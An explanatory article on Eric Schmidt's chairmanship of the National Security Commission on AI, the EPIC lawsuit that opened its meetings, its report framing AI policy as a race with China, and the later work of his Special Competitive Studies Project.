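# Eric Schmidt, the National Security Commission on AI and the case for competing with China

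## The commission, its chairman and the lawsuit over its secrecy

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who became a leading advocate in Washington for treating artificial intelligence as a national security issue. He was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google until 2015 and of its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. From 2016 he also led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology. In early 2019 he became chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary 15-member federal body that advised the President and Congress until October 2021. When the commission closed, he founded a private think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work.

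The commission's best-known message concerned China. In *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest" and urged the US government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Here, "China framing" means presenting AI policy chiefly as a contest with China that the United States must win. Someone who believes that China is strong in AI need not adopt this framing, and may think that AI policy should prioritize safety, for example, or an agreement between the two governments.

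### Creation, members and closed doors

Congress created the commission in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. It told the members to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defense needs, and listed topics ranging from workforce and research funding to the ethics of military use. One topic was how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage", so part of the China framing was in the commission's instructions before it met, although the list names no rival country.

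The Secretary of Defense chose two members and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees chose the other twelve. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), which opened the lawsuit described below, lists the members. Four worked for companies that sell cloud computing: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then chief executive of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research labs; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud business. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm. The vice chairman, Robert Work, was a former deputy secretary of defense. Most of the others came from research institutes and universities. The closest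 to a representative of civil society was Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation.

Under the original act the commission had until October 2020. Congress added a year in the next defense act, which moved the deadline for the final report to March 2021 and the commission's end to 1 October 2021.

At first the members worked in private. They had a staff of about 20 and split into four working groups, which met monthly, while the full commission met every other month. The full commission met in Arlington, Virginia, on 11 March 2019 and in Cupertino, California, on 20 May and 11 July. It announced each of these meetings only afterwards, in one case nine days later. For another meeting, in September, EPIC had to rely on a State Department schedule and a tweet from someone who had briefed the members. By the time of the complaint, on 27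 September 2019, the commission had held at least 13 closed meetings and received more than 100 briefings, and it had published no agenda or minutes for any of them. Its first report to Congress was four pages long and arrived more than five months late. Outsiders had one chance to contribute, in July 2019, when Schmidt and Work invited papers on five set questions through War on the Rocks, a national security website.

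The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a Washington non-profit that campaigns and litigates on privacy. In February 2019, before the commission first met, it wrote to the members to ask for public hearings. It then requested records from the Defense Department, which funded the commission, and on 11 September from the commission itself. It sued sixteen days later, although the law gives an agency at least 20 days to respond.

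### Two laws, one looking back and one looking forward

The suit rested mainly on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the two laws to the faces of the Roman god Janus, with FOIA looking backward and FACA forward. FOIA requires an agency to hand over existing records on request, unless an exemption applies. FACA requires a federal advisory body to announce its meetings in the Federal Register, hold them in public, and publish its papers without waiting for a request. The difference mattered a good deal for a body that would last three years, because FOIA could reveal what the commissioners had already read, but only FACA could let the public watch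 them before they voted.

EPIC first asked for a preliminary injunction to force quick processing of its FOIA requests. McFadden refused on 16 October 2019 because EPIC had not shown that delay would do it irreparable harm. The hearing revealed that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests. The government maintained that the commission did not need one.

McFadden rejected that position on 3 December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), relying almost entirely on the wording of the statutes. FOIA applies to any "establishment in the executive branch". Congress had placed the commission in the executive branch and labeled it an "independent establishment", which federal law defines as a kind of "establishment in the executive branch". An appeals court had drawn the same conclusion from nearly the same words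 in a 1990 case about a nuclear safety board. McFadden also noted that Congress had expressly exempted from FOIA a separate body created in the same act, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. He reasoned that Congress plainly knew how to write an exemption but had not written one for Schmidt's commission.

The government's lawyers pointed out that courts do not apply FOIA's definition literally inside the White House. The law does not cover a unit there whose sole job is to advise the President, since disclosure could intrude on the President's daily work. The lawyers argued for the same exemption for any body where FOIA would raise a separation-of-powers problem, and said it would do so here because the commission was part of the executive branch but members of Congress had appointed most of its members. McFadden answered that a court may interpret a statute to avoid a constitutional problem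 only when the text is ambiguous, and this text was not. Moreover, the White House exception exists to protect the President, and the government itself had stressed that the President had no control over the commission.

After losing on whether the commission was an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. Its lawyers could cite a line of decisions going back to 1973.

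McFadden's answer depended on a third statute, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which people can sue agencies for unlawful conduct. Three of EPIC's eight claims relied on it. On 1 June 2020 he told both sides that they were wrong to assume the 2019 ruling had made the commission an agency under the APA as well. FOIA and the APA had shared one definition of "agency", which the courts took to mean a body with "substantial independent authority", until Congress widened it for FOIA alone in 1974. The commission met only the wider definition. It could gather briefings and make recommendations, but it could not subpoena witnesses or make binding decisions. In 2019 McFadden had suggested in passing that the commission would meet the narrower definition too, but he now dismissed that remark as "dicta upon dicta", comments on which no ruling had depended.

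Because the commission was an agency only in FOIA's wider sense, EPIC lost its three APA claims. The federal government is immune from suit unless Congress waives the immunity, and the APA waives it only for agencies in the narrow sense. But the government also lost its main defense, which relied on older decisions. Even if those decisions were right, they concerned bodies with real authority of their own, which one might well contrast with mere advisers, and none dealt with a body that was an agency only in FOIA's wider sense.

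FACA covers a commission that Congress sets up by statute to advise the President, and McFadden thought the words fitted the AI commission "like a glove". The comparison with the Solarium Commission again supported this reading, since Congress had exempted that body from FACA as well. When Congress later extended the AI commission's life, it exempted a different advisory board from FACA but not this commission.

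The government's best remaining argument concerned drafts and internal discussion. FOIA's Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold such material, while FACA is partly meant to make it public, so a body subject to both laws might use FOIA to avoid the disclosure FACA intends. McFadden pointed out that FACA's duty to publish is expressly subject to FOIA's exemptions, so Congress had already settled how the two laws fit together. He reasoned that the risk of some papers staying hidden was a poor reason to excuse the commission from FACA altogether, and he left any real conflict over particular documents to be decided later.

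The lawyers also noted that FACA does not cover committees made up wholly of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and that the commissioners were formally federal employees. But Congress had appointed them for the life of a "temporary" organization, and they had other jobs and met at irregular intervals. On the government's reading, an agency could avoid FACA by putting its outside advisers on the payroll for a few days.

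FACA gives private groups no right to sue, so EPIC asked for mandamus, an order that compels officials to perform a clear legal duty. A court may grant mandamus only if the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy, and the dismissal of EPIC's APA claims had just left it without one. McFadden concluded that EPIC was entitled to writs requiring the commission and its officers to give timely notice of meetings, open them to the public and make their records available, along with a declaration that FACA imposed those duties. He left in place what the commission had already done in private, which EPIC had not asked him to undo.

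### What the records showed about China

The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the ruling, and published a recording and the papers, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). At its last important public meeting, on 1 March 2021, it voted on its 756-page final report. The commission held that meeting online, set aside one hour for it, and cited FACA in its Federal Register notice as a reason for opening it to the public.

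The records had started to arrive earlier, under the FOIA ruling. EPIC's case page lists fourteen monthly releases from the commission, from January 2020, when it released 105 pages, to February 2021, and several smaller releases from other agencies. The records were redacted. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Vaughn Index* (2020), a list that agencies give courts to justify what they withhold, begins with an orientation email from which staff had removed email addresses and a phone number. Later releases contained emails from Schmidt and other members and showed that he had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure.

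The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), the fullest material on China, came out in March 2020. It is a set of more than a hundred slides from May 2019, some of them duplicates. The unnamed author writes as "I" and sometimes as "we", and parts of the set look like the work of someone at Google. They include internal-style links that begin with "go/", a remark about customers whose "user journeys" will "never touch Google", and a slide on what "we" should do if China demanded the technology behind TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Some of the set probably began as one company's study of its competitors. It is good evidence of what the commission had in front of it, but no evidence of what the members concluded.

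The author divides the life of a technology into creation, adoption and iteration. The United States leads in creation. Adoption goes faster in China because there are fewer old systems to displace, the market is huge and dense, and the government helps. These reasons have little to do with scientific talent. Mobile payment is the main example. Few Chinese consumers had credit cards, so they went straight to payment apps, which handled $12.8 trillion in 2018, compared with $578 billion for PayPal, the American pioneer. In the iteration stage, companies with that many users improve the product, which may eventually overtake the original. The author expected self-driving cars and AI medical diagnosis to go the same way. Computer chips were the exception because the technology itself was the hard part, and China's chip industry was still about one-ninth the size of America's. In these slides,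 which country led in AI depended on whether leading meant inventing the technology or using it most widely.

The slides' chief example of government help was surveillance. One slide calls it "a killer application for deep learning", meaning that police contracts gave Chinese AI firms their early income. EPIC (2020) publicized that phrase and a line about "streets carpeted with cameras", and reported, not quite accurately, that the document highlighted the "draconian" consequences of China's use of AI. The word comes from a heading, "How could this become draconian?", over a list of steps that China might take later, and the slides just before it argue that Western press coverage had misdescribed China's social credit system. Privacy International, in *US body seeks mass surveillance as part of pandemic response*, went further and described a commission draft, obtained by EPIC, for "China-style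 mass surveillance in the US". If it meant these slides, the charge is wrong, because they describe what China was doing and contain no plan to copy it.

The critics did have some evidence, though. The author counts China's power to clear away regulation as an advantage, and complains that American medical AI was "mired" in privacy rules and drug-agency approvals. The commission's members showed similar impatience in their 2019 interim report, in which, according to EPIC, they criticized Europe's data protection law and called for more "government access to data on Americans".

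A slide on the importance of cooperation between the United States and China on AI fits least well with the China framing. The author quotes Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated arms control with Russia and saw no equivalent way of talking about AI, and warns that "we risk being left out of the discussions where norms around AI are set". Another slide gives the verdict on China's national AI plan as "too soon to say", because most advanced research was still happening in the West and many centrally planned projects had failed. Two years later Schmidt and colleagues told Congress that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They still recommended talks with rivals about AI and crisis stability, but as one part of a plan for winning. It is hard to reconstruct how the members moved from emphasizing cooperation to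 emphasizing winning, because the 2019 meetings where they would have debated this were closed.

### "In a transparent manner"

In the same testimony, on 12 March 2021, Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie said, "Over the past two years, we have operated in a transparent manner". They did not mention the lawsuit. Their statement is fair for the later part of that period, since the commission issued recommendations every few months from March 2020 and the public could watch its full meetings from July 2020. It is not fair for the first sixteen months, when no full meeting was open and the government fought in court against both of the laws that would have required more openness. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, an account independent of EPIC, found that the commission's activities were "little known to the public" two years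 after Congress created it. The commission may not have considered openness at the start. Its members received a briefing on best practices for advisory commissions in early 2019, and EPIC (2020) noted on obtaining a copy that it contained no advice on transparency or public participation.

The case ended in July 2021, when the two sides agreed to its dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). EPIC (2021) announced that the settlement resolved its claim for legal fees. EPIC told Bloomberg Law that it had forced open "key meetings", but did not claim to have opened all of them.

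The suit concerned access to the commission's meetings and records. McFadden did not consider whether the commission's advice was sound or whether any member had a conflict of interest. He treated it as a separate question whether the Constitution allows members of Congress to appoint most of an executive body.

The judge also did not rule on FACA's requirement that an advisory committee's membership be fairly balanced in the points of view it represents, which none of EPIC's eight claims raised. That requirement bears directly on a commission with so many technology executives. Courts can enforce it, at least sometimes. In *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2021), another judge of the same court described an order against a Justice Department commission on law enforcement, requiring it to take steps toward a balanced membership or print a notice in its report that it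 had violated FACA. A similar claim against Schmidt's commission might have been harder to win, since members of Congress, not a department, had picked 12 of its 15 members.

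## The final report's argument that China could take the lead in AI

The commission treated AI leadership as a national security matter as early as its interim report of November 2019. The executive summary of its *Final Report* contains the full argument. The commission argued that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage "in any field—civilian or military". It also argued that advances in AI build on themselves, so those who move first gain more than a brief lead. In its view, China has the means and the will to pass the United States within a decade, and the US government is neither organized for this contest nor investing enough to win it. The commission therefore urged the government to start spending much more and reorganizing itself at once.

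The commission worded its forecast in two ways that differ in meaning. In the executive summary, China is able to surpass the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change". In the introduction, the United States "will likely lose" its lead over the same period if it does not act. The first is a claim about China's capacity, and it could be true even if China never took the lead. The second is a claim about what is likely if the United States does not act, whereas the trends in the first could also change because China's progress slowed. The headline of Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* went further than either, replacing a possible loss of the lead with certain domination if the United States did not invest more.

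Neither wording defines "leader". It could mean the country with the best models, the one that uses AI most widely, or the one that gets the most military benefit from it. The premises are more plausible for some of these meanings than for others.

### Whether a lead pays and whether it lasts

The premise about advantage compares a machine with a human, but in a race between countries both sides have machines, and the question is how much it helps to have somewhat better ones. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, addressed this question in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026. He argues that better AI must first produce a specific competitive advantage, and that a government then needs a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage leads to profit or military success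 despite the adversary's response. Drawing on examples from chess, finance and cybersecurity, he finds that an AI advantage can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expects some decisive cases, but he also expects countermeasures and bottlenecks unrelated to AI to limit their number, and says the lead itself may be "too small and fleeting" to decide much.

In a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and the delegation of decisions to junior commanders. The commission disagreed with some of this less than it may seem, since it also wanted new ways of fighting and a trained workforce, and did not think having the best model would be enough. But it never explained how being ahead of China in AI,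 rather than using it well, would produce the benefits it described.

Parts of the report conflict with its premise that early leads compound. The commission asserts "significant first-mover advantages" in the conclusion of the executive summary, but it also wrote that AI tools spread "broadly and rapidly". NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the detailed plans that accompany the report, rejects export controls on algorithms as probably ineffective because the algorithms are already so widely available. Having the tools first is worth less if rivals soon have them too. The slides that the commission received in 2019 also included a counterexample from mobile payment, where Chinese apps had far outgrown the American pioneer.

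The commission's best reply is that software is almost the only part of AI that spreads quickly. Advanced chips, the machines that make them, data centers, skilled staff and armed forces that know how to use AI all take years to build. Schmidt made part of this point when he told Axios that hardware exports are much easier to control than algorithms. The commission could add that a short lead may matter a great deal if a crisis occurs during it, and that overpreparing for a mild contest does less harm than being unprepared for a serious one.

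This argument is persuasive about chips. The appeal to caution is weaker because it counts only the financial cost of preparing, while declaring a race may also make the other side hurry. The commission recognized this danger in warfare, warning in the final report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of pressure on states "to rapidly field new and untested systems".

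### Whether China is running the same race

The commission had considerable evidence of China's strength in AI. It called China an "AI peer" and found that its "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", according to The Washington Times (2021). China's aims are harder to establish. In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a June podcast from Brookings, the Washington research institute, two specialists both rejected the idea of a race. One of them, Kyle Chan, argued that American companies are chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do basically any cognitive task a human can, while China mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. He called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to Beijing's policy focus and the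 constraints on China's industry.

R. David Edelman, a former White House official, thought that power comes from spreading AI through an economy rather than from reaching a benchmark first. He said that in the United States the race is largely a rationalization for policies that have other motives, but that in China there is a real "political and economic imperative" that revolves around a race. So the commission may have been right that China is determined but wrong about its goal. China could get most of what it wants without ever having the best model, and the United States could fall behind in using AI even if it kept the best model. The commission recognized the second danger, at least in the military, where it thought slow adoption could cost the United States its advantage within a decade, but its talk of a single "leader" obscured the difference between having the best model and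 putting AI to use.

The premise about government is the best supported. In 2018 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed export controls. By March 2021 the department had not named any, and the commission called the delay unacceptable. The commission also found that Commerce, the Treasury and the State Department all lacked the technical staff to design such controls well.

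### What became of the recommendations

The commission wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That would have brought it near federal spending on biomedical research, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, puts actual spending in fiscal year 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, when the schedule called for $16 billion. Meeting the 2026 target would have required an almost tenfold increase in one year. The government was not moving toward such an increase. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported a budget request for 2027 with $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10% cut to non-defense research overall.

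Private money arrived instead, more than $109 billion of it in 2024 by CSIS's count. Even the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2024), attributed the "strong U.S. advantage" to research-heavy companies such as OpenAI and Google. This counts against the idea that the United States needed $32 billion a year of public research to stay ahead in the short run. CSIS replies that public and private research complement each other, because government pays for early work and for fields with little commercial return, such as interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside), and companies build on it later. If so, the effects of the shortfall may not show for years. The commission also wanted public computing resources to give more researchers access to computing power, a purpose that private money does not serve. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on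 Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted the commission's worry that consolidation in the AI industry was stifling competition.

The commission wanted the Pentagon to reach "a state of military AI readiness by 2025". It listed requirements, including shared digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, faster purchasing and performance goals, but the summary sets no threshold for readiness, so nobody can say exactly whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Military use of AI has grown. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes AI technologies as "diffusing widely", with new military and intelligence applications. The foundations the commission listed look less complete, though. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found that a Pentagon program for its own AI computing infrastructure had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and first appeared in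 the request for 2027.

The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to have several sources of them on American soil. The lead in 2021 was largely Taiwan's. At the report's launch, according to WestExec, vice chairman Work said the United States was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind, meaning that China might absorb Taiwan. The commission asked for a 40% tax credit for chip factories and at least $15 billion in subsidies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25% credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* reports that the agency responsible for the act's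 research programs dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw them.

Congress authorized chip subsidies, without funding them, in the defense act it passed in December 2020, before the final report existed, so the commission should not be credited with the later act. But it had been sending Congress recommendations since spring 2020 and may have influenced that first authorization.

The commission's proposed export controls mainly targeted chipmaking equipment. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny nearly all licenses to sell China the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese buyers had already been barred from buying the most advanced of these machines since 2019, according to *High Technology Competition*, a teaching text. American toolmakers were also under export controls, according to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent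 Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters report in The Financial Express.

The commission was much more cautious about the chips themselves. It warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could leave the United States less competitive. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only reporting rules and a ban on sales for uses such as mass surveillance. The Biden administration followed the commission's general aim of slowing China but went well beyond its advice on AI chips. On 7 October 2022 it stopped sales to China of leading AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment. Allen (2023) describes the rules as a reversal of nearly three decades of policy, in part because they applied regardless of the buyer or the chip's intended use.

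The controls have had mixed results. Nvidia first sold China slightly slower chips that the US government judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Officials tightened the rules in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. By June 2026 Chan thought the controls were limiting Chinese laboratories' computing power and slowing their progress, while Edelman observed that scarcity had forced those laboratories to become efficient. China's drive to make its own equipment, which critics sometimes blame on the controls, began long before the United States widened them, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

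The commission seems to have been only partly responsible for all this. It made its advice easy to adopt by supplying draft laws and executive orders. But The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, a hostile account, observed that the report "bolsters a widely held perception" among senior officials of both parties. The commission gave numbers and detail to a case that much of Washington already accepted, and the government then carried out the parts it was inclined to.

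### What the China framing leaves out

The commission defended ties with China even as it urged competition. It wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", a passage Klein quotes in *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the chapter on guarding American research, opposes cutting most academic links, citing American self-interest: 85% to 90% of the top Chinese students who earn doctorates at American universities stay in the country.

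The commission also wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Although nobody could verify such promises, the commission argued that they would still help, since a country that believes its rivals are not automating their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. This recommendation came closer to being fulfilled than most. The United States and Britain made the declaration in 2022, but Russia and China had not done so by early 2024, according to Foreign Affairs (2024). In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A paper published by the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy group, called the emphasis on human control "a modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control.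 The commission had presented human control as existing American policy, so its contribution to the American declaration was at most to get that policy stated plainly.

The report's treatment of civil liberties drew more criticism. The commission proposed risk assessments for government AI systems, independent auditing, stronger powers for the federal privacy oversight board, and ways for people to seek redress. These proposals were an advance on an earlier 263-page draft. In *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy had found that the draft used the words "privacy" and "fairness" but made no specific proposals to put them into effect. In *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), EPIC welcomed the new proposals but objected that none of them asked Congress to forbid any use of AI. EPIC argued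 that without express limits now, the technology would outpace attempts to regulate it.

EPIC read the report correctly. In *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commission declined "to draw all of the lines" on what should be permissible and left legal restrictions to a future task force. It was more definite about what government needed in order to use AI than about what limits to place on that use. Mandatory assessments would require agencies to follow a procedure, but an agency could complete it and still deploy the system.

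The commission's refusal to support a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons caused the sharpest dispute. It gave three main reasons: states had not agreed on a definition of such weapons, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the weapons' code, and Russia and China would probably sign and then cheat, so a treaty would restrain only countries that obey the law. It argued that well-tested autonomous weapons are lawful if a human commander authorizes their use. In the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the report "shocking and frightening" and predicted grave violations of international law. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's confidence with warnings that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to comply with the laws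 of war.

The commission's objection about verification is in tension with its nuclear proposal, where it accepted unverifiable promises from the same two governments. It could answer that a state has its own reasons to keep machines away from nuclear launch and that the United States gives up nothing by making the promise, while a ban would take away weapons that all three countries want. That is a fair argument against a total ban but a weaker one against partial limits, which the commission left possible if they ever became verifiable. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* pointed out that almost everyone accepts the nuclear exclusion and that the open question is which other constraints are needed. The commission had begun to answer this when it wrote that a weapon in a city may need more frequent human authorization than one underwater or in space, but it did not propose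 this as a rule.

### The gap in late 2026

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from American companies, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* also puts the distance at "only months". Edelman was less sure, saying in June that the American lead could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks. These figures are experts' impressions rather than measurements. In 2021 Axios reported a lead of "just a few years", but that figure concerned AI as a whole, including its military and economic uses, while the later ones concern the best language models. Comparing them therefore gives only a loose idea of how much of the distance China has closed.

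Benchmark scores alone would not show which country leads in AI, because they don't measure how widely each country uses it. China has some advantages in adoption. Edelman said that China has spare electricity and builds power plants faster, and that some American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models because these cost about 5% as much as American ones.

The commission's forecast covers the ten years to March 2031, so it has more than four years left. The result in 2031 will not by itself show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast assumed that existing trends would continue, and it is no longer clear that they have. The United States introduced chip subsidies and export controls, and private investment changed the trend in a way that the commission had not planned. If America still leads in 2031, the commission's supporters can say that the warning worked.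 If China leads, they can point to the missing research money and say that the country did too little. The forecast would be seriously undermined only if the United States had done almost nothing and stayed ahead, which became impossible to test once the subsidies and controls were introduced in 2022.

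## The Special Competitive Studies Project and Schmidt's views since 2021

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit, to keep advising the country on AI and other new technologies. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists a bipartisan board: Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman; Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became chief executive.

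The founders modeled their project on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Rockefeller's project was also a private study of national strategy, begun during the contest with the Soviet Union. Kissinger endorsed the comparison, saying, "We are at a similar historical moment today." Although the launch statement never mentions China, the choice of a Cold War model implies a rival.

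Schmidt committed his own money to SCSP from the start, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that month in *Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*. SCSP is a subsidiary of that fund, the Schmidt family's private foundation, and Schmidt was still SCSP's main funder in June 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*.

SCSP's team page from about 2025 listed 23 staff members below Bajraktari, 14 of whom had also worked for the commission. The 14 included the commission's chief of staff, its general counsel and the official who had made sure it complied with FACA, the open-meetings law at the center of EPIC's lawsuit. FACA and FOIA apply to government bodies, so the same people could now continue the work without opening their meetings or records to the public. SCSP's outside advisers have included four former commissioners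 (Eric Horvitz, Chris Darby, Mignon Clyburn and Jose-Marie Griffiths) and the technology investors Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman.

Schmidt was still chair in May 2026, when SCSP (2026) called him "SCSP Chair" in a post about one of his talks. A month later, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, called him the former chair. This was probably a mistake, since the article also called the 2026 AI+ Expo, SCSP's annual fair, the second one, when the second took place in 2025.

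### Reports, a fair and the question of influence

SCSP's early reports repeated the commission's warning. In September 2022, SCSP argued that the United States was unlikely to close "growing technology gaps with China" without "targeted action", according to Ignatius's *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?*. SCSP's later subjects include electric vehicles, the use of AI in espionage and the lessons of recent wars.

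Its proposals for the Pentagon are more specific. SCSP's report *Offset X Evolved*, described in Waterman (2025), *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*, proposes a Digital Command that would replace Cyber Command and also run electronic warfare and information operations. A Digital Warfare Corps, in effect a new branch of the armed forces, would staff it. A third new body would develop and fund new ways of fighting, eventually with one percent of defense spending. In SCSP's plan, better sensors would supply data, AI would turn the data into options for commanders, and autonomous weapons would carry out the commanders' decisions faster than an enemy could respond. The United States would then not need to match China "ship-for-ship or missile-for-missile". This argument for using AI well depends less on having the best model than the commission's talk of leadership did.

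The AI+ Expo is a free event in Washington where companies, soldiers, officials and students meet. In June 2025, Goldman saw Lockheed Martin staging demonstrations, OpenAI promoting its latest model and contestants flying drones in a cage. She found "soft lobbying" everywhere. Protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during Schmidt's speech. He told the audience he wanted a small amount of government money to go to companies building defensive drone swarms, many of which were exhibiting there.

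All this gives SCSP access to policymakers, and Schmidt has appeared before Congress as its chair, as the witness biographies *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023) and *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025) show. Its influence is much harder to document. Waterman reports no Pentagon commitment to create any of the new commands. Goldman thought Schmidt's view of AI as a matter of national competition was "increasingly the consensus view", but SCSP could share that consensus without having caused it. A law or order that adopted a distinctive SCSP proposal would be better evidence. A Digital Command would be a good test because few others were asking for one by that name.

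### How far behind Schmidt thinks China is

Schmidt has described the gap with China many times, and the records vary in quality. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes him directly. Mao and Patel also quote him directly in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, a student newspaper's report on a Harvard forum in November 2024, which includes the position he took at the forum a year earlier. His own essay for TIME, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (2025), is the most reliable source for late 2025.

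The 2026 records are rougher. Stellar Moments' *Eric Schmidt* (2026) is an unofficial summary of a talk in Davos. Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt* is a machine transcript of his Expo talk, a clip of which later spread in China. The clip dates from May 2026, since Schmidt mentions that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V4 model a week before. The source for his most recent statement, at a San Francisco conference on 22 October, is only a video caption from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

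| Date | Occasion | Schmidt's view of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Security conference | China level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 | Defense One |
| October 2023 | Harvard forum | United States ahead | Mao and Patel |
| November 2024 | Harvard forum | United States falling behind | Mao and Patel |
| About May 2025 | His own recollection a year later | China one to two years behind | Sozai |
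| December 2025 | TIME essay | American labs lead toward AGI; no figure | Schmidt |
| January 2026 | Davos | China six to 12 months behind | Stellar Moments |
| May 2026 | AI+ Expo | China within six months | Sozai |
| October 2026 | San Francisco conference | China about six months behind | China Daily |

The 2017 dates were the Chinese government's goals more than Schmidt's own estimate, according to Washington Examiner's *Google*. But he treated them as a forecast, and by his own later account it was wrong for both 2020 and 2025.

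Schmidt's November 2024 statement that the United States was already behind is hard to reconcile with his other statements, including his estimate six months later that China was one to two years behind. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* reports that in a Bloomberg interview, probably from the same period as the November statement, he said he had been wrong to think China was more than two years behind and that it had "caught up" or was "very close". The reversal may partly reflect a difference in subject, since at Harvard he was also talking about electricity, subsidies and chips, while his later figures mostly compare the best models.

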